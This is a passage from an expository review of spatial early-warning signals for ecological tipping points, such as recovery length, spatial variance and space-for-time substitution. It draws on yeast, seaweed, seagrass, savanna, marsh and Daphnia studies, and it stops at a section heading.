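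A single exponential also describes only small deviations from the normal density, for which growth removes the same fraction of the shortfall everywhere. Next to the bad patch the deviation is large, and below the critical density the yeast persists only through immigration, so density follows a different curve there than further out. L therefore depends on which patches are included in the fit. The half-point measure needs no fit, but it includes the steep part of the dip, so it reflects this low-density behaviour as well as the recovery rate near the normal density. This may be why it rose more than the exponential length.

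The good patches were also identical, so any drop in density near the boundary was due to the bad patch. In a real landscape, soil or food can vary, and a natural decline in quality towards the boundary would look like a long recovery length. An observer would have to know the normal density of each place and subtract it before looking for a dip.

Dispersal was constant too, because the experimenters moved the cells themselves, but animals may move more when conditions worsen. Since the recovery length L is √(K/λ), a fourfold increase in dispersal K doubles L even if the recovery rate λ hasn't changed. The longer recovery length would then be a false alarm, and the profile alone could not reveal this.

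Finally, the bad patch may itself bring collapse closer by draining cells from its neighbour. If the neighbour falls below its critical density, it becomes a bad patch too, and the collapse can spread along the row at a dilution factor that a uniform array would survive. Simulated populations in *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator* collapsed early in this way after local disturbances. A landscape that already contains a bad patch faces this risk whether or not anyone measures it. But if it collapses before the fold, L is still finite at that point, so no particular value of L can be expected to mark the collapse.

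### One moment in time

Jeff Gore explained to MIT News why recovery length is practical: "You could just measure it at one moment in time." A field worker would record population density in adjacent areas at increasing distances from the edge of a bad region, then use the resulting map to determine the recovery length.

One measurement is enough only if the profile has settled, and settling takes longer as the tipping point approaches. In the daily-step model with φ = 0.9 and D = 0.5, if a bad patch appears beside a healthy region and then holds the density at the boundary constant, the shortfall after five days has reached only 59% of its final value two patches out and 30% three patches out. Fitting an exponential to the first three patches then gives a recovery length of about 0.85 patches, compared with 1.53 once the profile has settled. At φ = 0.5, the profile has practically settled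 by the fifth day. A survey made that day would find a 1.5-fold difference in recovery length between the two populations, when the true difference is 2.7-fold. The yeast team avoided this error by waiting until the profiles were steady. In the field, an old boundary, such as the edge of a long-established fishing ground, is a better place to measure than a recent one.

A single profile also lacks a reference value to compare with. A recovery length of 1.53 patches could belong to very different populations, depending on how much their members move:

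| Dispersal rate D | φ that gives L = 1.53 patches | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 45 days |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 18 days |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 9.5 days |
| 1 | 0.82 | 5 days |

If dispersal is measured separately, for example by tagging animals, L can be converted into a recovery time. Even then, a recovery time of 9.5 days is a sign of danger only for a population that normally recovers in two days. Gore's team could interpret a given recovery length in yeast because they had measured recovery lengths at a series of dilution factors and already knew the dilution factor at which the cultures collapsed.

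Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, show that using a reference value can reverse the trend in spatial variance before a tipping point. In some of their simulated networks, the variance across units fell as weakening links pushed the network towards a tipping point, whereas a warning signal should rise. Strong links had held the units at very different levels, and these levels converged as the links weakened. When they subtracted each unit's own average state far from the tipping point, the variance rose steadily in the same networks. This baseline is the mean of five readings taken under mild stress, so the method needs a short history of readings from each unit.

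Earlier profiles at the same boundary can also serve as the reference for recovery length, as in the run where the team watched the yeast deteriorate. Without an earlier profile, an observer can compare boundaries under different levels of stress on the same day, as a later experiment did to test recovery length with seaweed on a rocky shore. This is again a space-for-time substitution, and it assumes that organisms disperse at the same rate at every boundary.

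## Simulated landscapes that show when recovery length fails

In the yeast rows, the damage beside a bad patch always stopped within a few patches, so Dai and colleagues could measure how far it reached. In simulated landscapes, damage can also keep spreading until nothing healthy is left, and this can begin well before the fold.

### Holes in a harvested landscape

Van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator for Loss of Ecosystem Resilience*, simulated vegetation under a steady harvest, such as grazing. The biomass N, in grams per square metre, changes each day by

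growth = N(1 − N/10) − cN²/(N² + 1)

The part before the minus sign is growth towards a ceiling of 10 g. The rest is the harvest, which approaches its maximum, c, where vegetation is thick. The harvest takes the largest share of the biomass at N = 1, so only thick vegetation outgrows it. At c = 2 the biomass settles at 7.3 g if it starts above 2.0 g, and at 0.7 g if it starts below that.

The team raised c from 1.8 to 2.8. Setting growth to zero shows that the high state vanishes in a fold at about 2.60.

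The simulations used two landscapes. One was a continuous 100 m by 100 m square across which biomass diffused. The other was a network of 100 patches with a 4% chance of a link between any two, so a typical patch had four neighbours. Each simulation started at full biomass, and then all biomass was removed from 1% of the landscape (a 10 m square or one patch) or 5% (a 22 m square, or a patch and its four neighbours). Recovery time was how long the centre of the cleared area took to return to within 0.1 g of its earlier biomass.

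At low harvest rates the hole healed, because biomass moved in from the surroundings. At higher rates some holes set off a collapse of the whole landscape, which the team called induced collapse. The network also had a range of harvest rates at which a hole neither healed nor spread.

A simple calculation shows how an emptied patch can fail to recover. In the network at c = 2.45, a full patch holds 6.1 g. If 2% of the difference in biomass between linked patches crosses each day, an emptied patch with four full neighbours refills to only about 1.1 g. At that level, the neighbours send in 0.37 g a day, which equals the amount by which the harvest exceeds the patch's growth. The neighbours settle at 5.7 g, well above the 3.5 g below which they would collapse too.

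### Fronts and the Maxwell point

Whether a wide hole heals depends on which way its front, the boundary between the two states, moves. *Resilience of Alternative States in Spatially Extended Ecosystems* (van de Leemput, van Nes and Scheffer, 2015) used the same harvest equation in one dimension, starting half of a strip in the high state and half in the low state. At c = 2.2 the high state spread until it covered the strip, and at c = 2.5 the low state did. The front stood still at c = 2.3487, the Maxwell point, where neither state advances on the other.

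Diffusion carries biomass across the front from the full side to the empty side. Places that it lifts above the threshold grow towards the high state, and places that it drags below the threshold decline towards the low one. On a graph of growth against biomass, the front stands still when the area of positive growth above the threshold equals the area of negative growth below it. Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen (2026), in *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world*, give the front's speed as

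speed = (V_low − V_high) / ∫ (du/dz)² dz

V is the potential, whose downhill slope at each biomass is the growth rate there, so the numerator is the difference between the two areas. The integral adds up the squared steepness of the front profile u(z). The high state advances when the speed is positive.

Near the Maxwell point the numerator is close to zero, so fronts move slowly. At the lower of the two dispersal rates in the 2017 landscape, 2.5 m² a day, the formula gives a front speed of about 10 cm a day at c = 2.4. A front would then take about 500 days to cross half the landscape.

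Ecologists can mistake such a front for a fixed boundary. In 1993, patches of clear water with submerged plants appeared in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, and observers thought the clear and turbid water were coexisting stably. By 1999 the plants had spread through almost the whole lake. Because a front keeps its shape as it moves, the recovery length measured across it can look steady while the healthy region shrinks.

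The harvest equation also gives the recovery time for small disturbances, which the formula √(K/λ) converts to a recovery length. The table uses the lower dispersal rate.

| Harvest rate c | Healthy biomass | Recovery time | Recovery length | A very wide hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 7.7 g | 1.8 days | 2.1 m | heals |
| 2.0 | 7.3 g | 2.1 days | 2.3 m | heals |
| 2.35 (Maxwell point) | 6.4 g | 3.3 days | 2.9 m | stays as it is |
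| 2.55 | 5.5 g | 7.2 days | 4.3 m | spreads |
| 2.60 (just before the fold) | 5.0 g | 26 days | 8.1 m | spreads |

Recovery length has grown by only a third by the Maxwell point. It doubles at about c = 2.55, when a wide enough hole could already have destroyed the landscape. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) makes the general point that a state can become easier to leave before recovery inside it has slowed much. How early this happens varies, since the Maxwell point lies about 70% of the way from the lower fold to the upper one in the harvest model, but exactly halfway in the Allen–Cahn equation, the simple two-state model that Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen use.

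### Slow healing warns of induced collapse

A small hole can still close past the Maxwell point. At c = 2.55 and the lower dispersal rate, the hole covering 1% of the continuous landscape closed.

Whether a hole is small depends on dispersal. Biomass spreads over a distance proportional to the square root of the dispersal rate, so only the hole's width relative to that distance matters. The team's two dispersal rates differ fivefold, as do the areas of their two holes. Apart from effects at the edges of the landscape, the 5% hole at high dispersal is therefore equivalent to the 1% hole at low dispersal, with all distances 2.2 times larger. Both could trigger collapse before the fold, and the 5% hole at low dispersal did so even more readily.

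*Antagonism between killer yeast strains as an experimental model for biological nucleation* describes laboratory experiments with droplets of one toxin-producing strain on a lawn of another. The invader was the stronger killer, but it spread only from droplets above a critical size.

In the simulations of van de Leemput and colleagues, healing slowed steadily as the harvest approached the rate at which that hole would stay open or spread. The area the hole affected, the study's closest equivalent to a recovery length, also grew steadily. Slow healing therefore warns of induced collapse, which can come before the fold. The warning applies only to holes of the size tested, so clearing 10 m squares reveals little about the effect of a fire that clears 50 m.

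*Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass* describes a similar field experiment in Mauritania. Researchers cleared plots of 1 m² and 9 m² on a tidal flat, where plants higher up dry out more. Recovery was six times slower in the high zone than in the low one. Large clearings in the low zone closed faster than small ones in the high zone, so stress mattered more than clearing size. No meadow collapsed, so the experiment cannot show how close the high zone was to a tipping point.

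Real landscapes are also uneven. When van de Leemput and colleagues let the growth rate vary between 0.8 and 1.2 per day from place to place and cut holes at random, healing still slowed on average before collapse, but it varied a lot from hole to hole. Correcting for hole size, or for the emptied patch's number of neighbours, removed some of this variation.

Unevenness can also stop a front, and Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen show that crossing a tipping point may then shift only part of a region. Banerjee, Baudena and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems*, modeled drylands and the border between savanna and forest, and found that spatial patterns can let an ecosystem avoid tipping. At the humid savanna border, those patterns came from differences in the environment.

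Smooth gradients are a particular problem for recovery length. In the 2015 study, van de Leemput and colleagues simulated a strip on which growing conditions improved steadily from one end to the other, and the front settled where conditions crossed the Maxwell point. If stress rises everywhere, the front moves to the new location of that point. Conditions at the front stay the same, so the recovery length there should barely change while the healthy area shrinks, and an observer would do better to track the front's position.

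Zelnik, Arnoldi and Loreau (2018), in *The Impact of Spatial and Temporal Dimensions of Disturbances on Ecosystem Stability*, simulated a population with a strong Allee effect under conditions in which it always recovered from one disturbance. When disturbances came often enough, the damaged areas clustered and the whole population could collapse. Neither recovery length nor the time a single damaged area takes to heal accounts for how often disturbances occur.

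### How many recovery lengths fit in the landscape

In *The three regimes of spatial recovery* (2019), Zelnik, Arnoldi and Loreau later examined how dispersal, growth and landscape size together determine recovery, and distinguished three regimes. In the isolated regime, each place regrows by itself. In the rescue regime, healthy neighbours refill the damaged area, often through an advancing front. In the mixing regime, dispersal spreads the damage over the whole system before much regrowth happens.

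The regime depends on the effective system size, S√(r/d), where S is the length of the landscape, r the local growth rate and d the dispersal coefficient. In the model, small deviations also shrink at the rate r, so the recovery length is √(d/r) and the effective size is the number of recovery lengths that fit in the landscape.

Mixing dominates when that number falls below roughly ten. The isolated regime begins at system sizes above 2uτ, where u is the speed of the front, about 1 in the model's units, and τ is the time a damaged place would need to regrow alone. Fronts from both sides can cover 2uτ in that time, so a larger system regrows before they can cross it. A yeast patch below its critical density never regrows alone, so its τ is infinite and only the rescue and mixing regimes remain.

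As a tipping point approaches, r falls and the effective size shrinks, which pushes the system towards mixing. Zelnik and colleagues interpret the yeast result this way. Recovery length grows as the population moves towards mixing, but it is measurable only in the rescue regime, because in the mixing regime the front is longer than the system.

The yeast row had five good patches, and its half-point recovery length reached about 2 patches. If the dip was exponential, the recovery length was about 2.9 patches and the effective size was 1.7. At the lowest stress, the half-point length was just under 0.5 patches and the effective size was still only about 7. By the rule of ten, the row was in the mixing regime throughout.

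Requiring ten recovery lengths seems too strict, since the team saw clear dips. Ten is a rough figure for a complete front, but the shortfall drops to 5% within three. By that standard, five patches are enough for recovery lengths up to about 1.7 patches, and the most stressed yeast rows would have needed about nine patches.

A row that is too short makes the measured recovery length too low. If cells cannot leave beyond the fifth patch and the observer takes that patch's density as normal, a true half-point length of 2 patches is measured as about 1.3 in the model for small shortfalls. However slow recovery becomes, the measured value never exceeds about 1.5. The yeast team's value was higher, so presumably they took normal density from somewhere else, or the very low density beside the bad patch lengthened the dip in density.

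Fragmentation can cancel the increase in recovery length. If recovery becomes four times slower and habitat loss cuts dispersal to a quarter, √(d/r) doesn't change. In the daily yeast model, a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the recovery length at 0.57 patches if the dispersal rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. The dip looks the same although the population is much closer to collapse. The fluctuation signal would still increase, with the standard deviation across the ring of ten patches rising by about 80%.

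The effect of habitat loss also depends on which sites are lost. Zelnik and colleagues removed sites from a simulated network of 2,000. Removing sites at random lengthened the paths between the remaining sites and moved the network towards the isolated regime, while removing them from the edge moved it towards mixing. They kept the growth rate fixed in these runs, so they did not simulate the cancellation, which is inferred from the formula.

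### Disturbances without an edge

For stress that fades gradually, the measure that Renslow and colleagues proposed in place of recovery length is a weighted sum:

measure = ∫ p(x) f(x) dx

Here p(x) is the strength of the disturbance at each place, and f(x) is the population density there or any other quantity whose recovery matters. A rough estimate of p(x) can be enough. With three measured points, the measure had a correlation of 0.99 with recovery time in a simulated microbial mat. The measure is an amount, not a distance, so a stronger disturbance changes it even if the population recovers just as fast. Comparing two sites therefore requires measuring the disturbance on the same scale and accounting for differences in its strength.

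Suppose stress peaks at one end of a region and fades exponentially with a length of 3 patches. In the equation for small shortfalls, slowing growth enough to stretch the recovery length from 1 patch to 2 makes recovery take four times as long, but the half-point length, counted from the peak, rises only from 3.2 to 4.2 patches. The shortfall multiplied by the stress and summed over the region rises 3.6-fold, which is much closer to the change in recovery time.

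This calculation uses the shortfall in density, whereas Renslow and colleagues used the density itself. In their mat, slow swimmers lingered in the light, so a high density there meant slow recovery. In a population that stress thins out, a high density in the stressed zone means fast recovery, so the original measure has to be read in reverse. Renslow and colleagues also did not resolve how the measure behaves where a barrier keeps the population from returning, as might happen around a hole that neither heals nor spreads.

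## Plots compared instead of years on a rocky shore and in a savanna

Ecologists testing recovery length in nature rarely have decades to watch one boundary deteriorate. Most compare places under different amounts of stress at about the same time, and treat them as stages that a single place would pass through. How well this space-for-time substitution works depends on where the differences in stress come from. Researchers created them on a rocky shore by thinning seaweed, and used existing differences in rainfall in an East African savanna.

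### Turf beneath a thinned canopy

*Cystoseira amentacea* is a large seaweed that forms a canopy over rocks between the tide marks, with many smaller species living underneath. Where the canopy disappears, a low mat called algal turf can take over.

The evidence for a tipping point comes mainly from a seven-year experiment by Benedetti Cecchi, Tamburello and colleagues (2015), reported in *Experimental Perturbations Modify the Performance of Early Warning Indicators of Regime Shift*. They applied different levels of lasting disturbance to canopies on a rocky shore. Turf invaded as the canopy shrank, and the community underneath collapsed where they had removed the whole canopy. Their model had a critical threshold between a canopy state and a turf state. When they added a short extra disturbance, several plots switched back and forth between the two. This suggests that there are two distinct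 states, but also shows that a shift to turf is not always permanent.

The threshold may exist only while something keeps the canopy thin. Tamburello and colleagues (2019) damaged a related seaweed, *Cystoseira brachycarpa*, to varying degrees and found that it recovered from any partial loss. Turf or urchin-grazed rock expanded only after complete removal, and then only if nutrients were scarce or grazing was intense.

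Rindi, Dal Bello, Dai, Gore and colleagues tested recovery length on this kind of shore in *Direct observation of increasing recovery length before collapse* (2017). They thinned the canopy to different degrees and measured how far turf spread into the thinned areas from adjacent, badly degraded patches. Turf spread further where they had removed more of the canopy, and Rindi called the increase marked in the doctoral thesis *Vectors of change leading to tipping points in marine benthic ecosystems* (2016).

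This is good evidence that the yeast result carries over to a natural community, but the explanation could differ. A thinner canopy may both resist turf less and let it spread more easily, and the measured distance does not separate the two effects. That distance is a recovery length only if the turf has stopped advancing, and surveying the same edge twice would show whether it has.

Canopy loss, the control parameter in this experiment, is directly visible, so measuring canopy cover is a simpler way to get a warning where the threshold is already known. Recovery length is more useful where nobody knows how much loss the canopy can withstand.

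Rindi, Mintrone, Benedetti-Cecchi and colleagues (2024) later repeated the test in seagrass, in *Spatial signatures of an approaching regime shift in Posidonia oceanica meadows*. They thinned the leaf canopy by 0 to 100% at the edge of areas where the seagrass had died and turf covered the remains. Recovery length, measured as how far turf had spread from that edge, rose linearly with thinning.

Theory predicts that recovery length rises at an increasing rate near a fold, rather than in a straight line. If recovery length follows the ε^(−1/4) law and the tipping point is at 75% canopy loss, it should be about 11% above its starting value at 25% loss, 32% above it at 50% and 97% above it at 70%. The law holds only close to the fold, so a linear rise does not contradict it, but a linear rise has no acceleration that an observer could use to estimate where the threshold is.

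### Patchiness in the same canopies

The group also tested the statistics that don't require a measured boundary. In *Experimental evidence of spatial signatures of approaching regime shifts in macroalgal canopies*, Rindi, Dal Bello and Benedetti-Cecchi (2018) removed between 0 and 100% of the canopy along transects (lines of sampling points) and followed them for two years. The shift to turf came at about 75% canopy loss. Spatial variance, spatial skewness and the low-frequency part of the spatial spectrum rose as the canopy thinned, but Moran's I did not. The first three measures fell or stopped rising beyond the transition.

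A spatial spectrum splits the variation along a transect into waves of different widths, with the broadest waves at the lowest frequencies. Slow recovery among connected places strengthens the broadest patterns most, as in the ring of ten patches, so it should appear as a rise at low frequencies.

Broad patterns grew while neighbours became no more alike, possibly because Moran's I is divided by the total variance. If patterns of every width double in amplitude, Moran's I stays the same, but low-frequency power quadruples unless it is also divided by the variance. The canopy would then have become patchier at all scales, which noise alone could cause.

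In the 2015 experiment, autocorrelation, standard deviation and skewness all rose significantly as the canopy approached the threshold. Once the extra disturbance made some plots switch between states, overall variance rose but autocorrelation did not change. Switching can raise variance without slow recovery. A plot that spends half its time at 10% turf cover and half at 70% has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, however quickly it settles after each switch. Benedetti-Cecchi and colleagues concluded from a power analysis that autocorrelation was the better signal when fluctuations were mild and standard deviation when they were strong.

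The spatial signals worked less well in the seagrass. Spatial variance, Moran's I and the low-frequency spectrum gave no useful signal of degradation, and skewness fell as thinning increased, whereas it had risen in the seaweed. Two researchers ran both experiments, so the difference probably comes more from the ecosystems than from how the teams worked. Recovery length was the only spatial signal that rose in both experiments.

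### A rainfall gradient in the Serengeti

Eby, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Alternative stable states and spatial indicators of critical slowing down*, looked for the same statistics in the Serengeti-Mara ecosystem of Tanzania and Kenya. They used a vegetation map from 2000 with cells 30 m wide and rainfall data at a resolution of 2.5 km. Their data suggested that grassland and woodland are alternative stable states and that rainfall is one possible cause of shifts between them. More rain is the stress for a grassland because it brings the grassland closer to being overtaken by trees.

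Before using the data, the savanna researchers used a vegetation model to check that a series of places along a gradient should show the same rise in indicators as one place over time. In the real savanna, all four indicators (spatial variance, spatial skewness, the correlation between neighbouring cells and the low-frequency part of the spectrum) rose from grassland towards woodland.

An earlier conference abstract by Eby, Agrawal and colleagues (2014), *Leading indicators of grassland to woodland transitions along a spatial gradient*, reported that the indicators rose before grass cover dropped sharply and changed far more than average cover did. The indicators worked best during the initial decline of the grass.

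### How much of the signal is grass cover

In *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts*, Nijp, Temme and colleagues (2019) re-examined the savanna and offered two less interesting explanations for the pattern.

One is arithmetic. Each cell on the map is either grass or woodland. If a share p of the cells is grass, and grass counts as 1 and woodland as 0, then

variance = p(1 − p)

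skewness = (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p))

Neither formula depends on where the trees are or how quickly anything recovers.

| Grass cover | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.048 | −4.1 |
| 80% | 0.160 | −1.5 |
| 65% | 0.228 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 |

Both statistics rise as grass cover falls towards half. The variance more than triples as cover falls from 95% to 80%, a drop of less than a sixth, but grows by only 10% as cover falls from 65% to 50%. These results match both observations in the 2014 abstract, that the indicators changed more than the mean and that they worked best early in the decline.

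A common remedy is coarse-graining, which replaces blocks of cells with their average so that the map is no longer just zeros and ones. When Nijp and colleagues did this to the Serengeti-Mara data, the dependence on mean cover remained, even after the spatial patterns had disappeared. This is expected if the cells are independent, because the average of 16 cells has a variance of p(1 − p)/16, where p is mean cover. This variance is smaller than that of a single cell but changes with p in the same way. They concluded that variance and skewness largely reflected the change in mean cover along the gradient, and they advise against using either on maps of categories.

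The other explanation is soil. On a soil map, the forest largely followed the clayey soils of the valleys and the loamy soils of the uplands. Trees that follow a valley make neighbouring cells alike even when recovery is not slow. This could account for the neighbour correlation and the spectrum, the two indicators that average cover explains less well.

The soil explanation is less secure than the arithmetic. It rests on a visual comparison of maps, and Nijp and colleagues warn that soil data are often too uncertain at the scale of vegetation patches for a proper test. The explanation must also account for the increase in correlation along the gradient. If suitable soils were equally common everywhere and trees filled them equally, the correlation would be equally high along the whole gradient. To produce an increase, either rain would have to let trees fill those soils more completely,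 or the soils would have to change along the gradient.

How the vegetation is classified can also create a signal. In a woodland in Sudan, a third type of ground cover, probably herbaceous plants, took up about 33% of the area. Vegetated cover was 47% when this type was counted as bare soil and 80% when it was counted as vegetation. The choice changed the skewness and one spectral measure by well over 100%.

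Regular vegetation patterns also complicate the comparison. Where plants help close neighbours but compete with more distant ones, vegetation forms patches or bands, and the usual statistics fail to signal a coming shift. *Vegetation Patterning Can Both Impede and Trigger Critical Transitions* (2025) describes a savanna model in which these patterns allow trees to survive in conditions where a non-spatial model predicts collapse to grassland. In other conditions, unstable patterns caused a collapse that the non-spatial model did not predict. The statistics could therefore differ between patterned and unpatterned savanna along a gradient for reasons unrelated to slow recovery.

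### What the substitution requires

Space-for-time substitution assumes that all sites follow the same dynamics, differ only in stress, and are near their steady states. An experiment can largely meet these conditions. The seaweed researchers chose how much canopy each plot lost, so thinning did not have to coincide with differences in the rock or wave exposure. Rainfall in the Serengeti varies naturally, so comparing sites there also includes the effects of anything else that changes with rainfall.

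Sites under the same stress can respond differently because their terrain differs. Nijp and colleagues simulated drying on a straight slope and in a rolling Californian landscape. Vegetation on the slope returned suddenly once rainfall reached 225 mm a year. In the hills, it declined and returned gradually, and some survived at 75 mm a year in places that received run-off. Ordering flat and hilly sites together by rainfall would mix a system that has a tipping point with one that barely has one.

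Noise can also differ between sites. In the φ model, a site with φ = 0.5 and twice the noise variance has the same spatial variance as a site with normal noise and φ = 0.79. An observer who assumed equal noise would infer a recovery time of 4.3 days instead of 1.4.

Nijp and colleagues found areas with few trees around scattered homesteads in Sudan, probably because of firewood cutting or livestock. The width of such a clearing might depend more on how far people walk for firewood than on how fast trees grow back.

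*Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass* gives an example from a natural gradient on a Mauritanian tidal flat. Seagrass recovered more slowly higher on the shore, but in the statistical analysis, the density of the microbial film on the sediment and the rate of sediment build-up best explained recovery speed. Height on the shore may therefore reflect several changes at once, including drying.

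The steady-state condition is hardest to meet near a tipping point. If a drought hits every site five years before a survey, a site with a recovery time of one year has lost over 99% of the effect by then, while one with a recovery time of 20 years retains 78%. The slow site then looks more damaged by its normal conditions than it is.

Even a gradient that meets all three conditions shows only part of a fold. A sharp drop in grass cover at some rainfall level could also reflect a smooth but steep response. Showing two stable states requires evidence that the system shifts at one level of stress when conditions worsen and returns at another when they improve. Nijp and colleagues point out that such evidence is hard to get when climate is the stress, because nearly everywhere is warming.

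### Moving the plants along the gradient

van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues (2017), in *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, dealt with some of these problems by transplanting the plants. A tidal marsh has a natural stress gradient, since its lower edge spends more time under water. At two Dutch sites, they moved blocks of cordgrass 25 cm square, together with 40 to 50 cm of soil, to six heights on the shore. At each height they clipped five blocks and left five as controls, so each site had 60 blocks. Comparing clipped with unclipped plants at the same height separates slow recovery from generally poor growth.

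Clipped plants regrew more slowly the longer they spent under water. A similar experiment in Maryland, with a different plant grown in pipes at nine heights, gave the same result, although its plants survived being submerged up to about 90% of the time. The trend was similar across marshes with very different limits, so a recovery rate from one marsh does not indicate how close another marsh is to its limit.

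They also measured recovery from about 25 years of aerial photographs, by timing how long each 25 cm cell that lost its vegetation took to regain it. Some cells were still bare when the photographs ended, and the calculation has to include them. If six cells recover after 5 years each and four are still bare after 20, the estimated rate is 6 recoveries in 110 cell-years, or a mean recovery time of about 18 years. Leaving out the bare cells would give 5 years. Because bare cells are most common where recovery is slowest, omitting them would hide the trend the researchers were looking for.

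In the photographs, recovery slowed steadily along the whole gradient. Spatial variance and neighbour correlation hardly changed until the marsh was under water about 32% of the time, then rose steeply towards the tipping point at 47%. The rise was significant at only one of the two Dutch sites. In Rindi's thesis, thin layers of microscopic algae on rock also took longer to recover as the researcher warmed them, but the statistical indicators did not signal the slowdown.

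| | Seaweed canopy | Seagrass meadow | Savanna gradient | Dutch marshes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the stress | Researchers | Researchers | Nature | Nature, plus transplants |
| Recovery length or time | Rose | Rose | Not measured | Rose at both sites |
| Spatial variance | Rose | No useful signal | Rose | Significant at one of two sites |
| Spatial skewness | Rose | Fell | Rose | Not measured |
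| Neighbour correlation | Did not rise | No useful signal | Rose | Significant at one of two sites |
| Low-frequency spectrum | Rose | No useful signal | Rose | Not measured |

The direct measures rose in every case where they were taken, but each statistic failed at least once. The savanna is the only case where every statistic behaved as theory predicts, but it is also the case where differences between sites were least controlled.

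The direct measures are much less convenient than a snapshot, because the marsh researchers needed 25 years of photographs or a summer of clipping. Recovery length is as convenient as a snapshot only where a suitable boundary already exists.

### When sites and years disagree

Ecologists also use space-for-time substitution to forecast the effects of climate change, most often by predicting where a species could live from the climate where it lives now. They can check such forecasts against tree rings, which record how much each tree grew every year.

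Perret, Evans and Sax (2024), in *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response*, predicted ponderosa pine growth from differences in climate between sites and, separately, between years, then compared both sets of predictions with actual growth since 1980. The predictions based on sites were wrong in both size and direction, while those based on years matched the observations well. The two sets of predictions diverged further in scenarios that ran to the end of the century.

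Evans, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering space-for-time substitution in climate change ecology*, use this as a central example of how the method can mislead. They report that the pines grow faster in warmer places but slower in warmer-than-average years. Kelly Heilman, a co-author, reports a similar conflict in another pine, *Pinus edulis*, whose responses across space and over time had opposite signs in more than half of its range.

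A made-up example shows how both patterns can be true. Suppose trees at sites with average temperatures of 8, 10 and 12 °C grow rings 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 mm wide, and at every site a year that is 1 °C warmer than usual makes the ring 0.1 mm narrower. From the differences between sites, we would predict that 1 °C of warming adds 0.1 mm, but the trees already growing at each site lose 0.1 mm. The trees at the warm sites may come from populations that adapted to warmth over many generations, and a tree at a cool site cannot adapt in this way within a few decades.

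These tests show that a clean trend across sites is not evidence that a single site will follow it. They concern average growth, so they do not show that variance or recovery length would also change sign. The savanna study depended on the assumption that all sites respond in the same way, which fails in the pines.

Repeated measurements at fixed sites avoid the assumption that differences between plots can stand in for changes over time. *Increasing Instability of a Rocky Intertidal Meta-Ecosystem* reports on sites along 260 km of the Oregon coast that researchers cleared every year. Over a decade, recovery slowed and became more variable in all cases, which the study attributes to outside conditions, including marine heat waves. The communities persisted and none had shifted to another state, so it is too early to know whether the slowing was a warning.

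## Spatial and temporal statistics compared in Daphnia populations and whole lakes

The most direct way to test whether a snapshot can replace a long record is to compute spatial and temporal statistics on the same collapse. Ecologists have done this with water fleas in the laboratory and with whole lakes. In most of these experiments, they caused the collapse themselves and kept an untreated population or lake for comparison, which also shows how often false signals appear.

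### Water fleas on shrinking rations

For *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, Drake and Griffen (2010) raised replicate populations of *Daphnia magna*, a small freshwater crustacean, giving some less and less food and the others a constant supply. The University of Georgia, in *Study may help predict extinction tipping point for species*, put the tipping point at about day 300. The last underfed population died out on day 416, while the populations on constant food persisted.

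This tipping point is a transcritical bifurcation, unlike the fold in the yeast. The healthy steady density falls gradually to zero, where it meets the extinct state. In the simplest model, halving the distance to the tipping point halves the steady density and doubles the recovery time. Near a fold, halving the distance lengthens recovery by only about 40%, and the density can still be high when the population collapses. A count of animals is therefore a more useful warning for the water fleas than for the yeast.

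Drake and Griffen tracked four indicators, listed in *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) as the CV, autocorrelation, skewness and spatial correlation. All four showed evidence of slowing as early as around day 190, which was 110 days, or about eight generations, before the transition. Populations on constant food did not show this pattern.

Spatial correlation gave a warning in *Daphnia*, whereas it did not rise in the connected yeast. But three other indicators gave a warning alongside it, so the *Daphnia* experiment gives no reason to prefer it to them. Two indices that combined indicators improved the prediction further, but they cannot show how well spatial correlation would have done alone.

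Weak exchange between parts of a habitat can make spatial correlation a good signal. Drake and Griffen's later, separate experiment, reported in *Experimental demonstration of accelerated extinction in source-sink metapopulations* (2013), gives realistic exchange rates. They kept *Daphnia* in flat 700 ml containers, some of which had two or four chambers joined by holes 2 mm wide. About 23% of juveniles and 3% of small adults moved to an adjacent chamber each day.

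Suppose two chambers exchange a fraction m of their animals daily, and growth and noise act as in the φ model. The sum of the two deviations shrinks by φ each day, because movement does not change it. The difference between them shrinks by φ(1 − 2m). The correlation between the chambers then depends on φ as follows:

| Share moving each day | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
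| 23% | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

At 3% exchange, each chamber also has 83% of the variance of an isolated population when φ is 0.9. A patch in the ring of ten with D = 0.5 had only 37%. Weak exchange thus leaves the temporal signal mostly intact while the spatial signal grows, though the latter becomes large only close to the tipping point.

Measuring that correlation in small habitats takes more than one census. With two chambers, one is always as far above their mean as the other is below it, so Moran's I is −1 however the animals behave. With four chambers in a row, it averages −0.33 when the chambers are unrelated. Researchers therefore have to combine counts from many days or many replicate populations, even for a spatial correlation. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.20 from zero at two standard errors takes about 100 independent pairs of counts.

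Chambers can also differ for reasons unrelated to recovery. In one four-chamber container from the 2013 experiment, with food in two of the chambers, the population went through four baby booms, three of them largely confined to a single unfed chamber. Compared with an even supply, concentrating the food in some chambers also raised the CV of the whole population and made extinction more likely. An observer could not tell from a rising CV whether the total food supply was falling or had only become patchier.

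Drake and Griffen found in 2010 that the signals were much harder to use without populations on constant food for comparison. Numbers fluctuated before the food decline began, which obscured the trend. Adult numbers in the four-chamber container also oscillated for about five weeks before settling. Replicates on constant food go through the same early fluctuations, so comparing the two groups removes their effect.

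### Fish that moved before they disappeared

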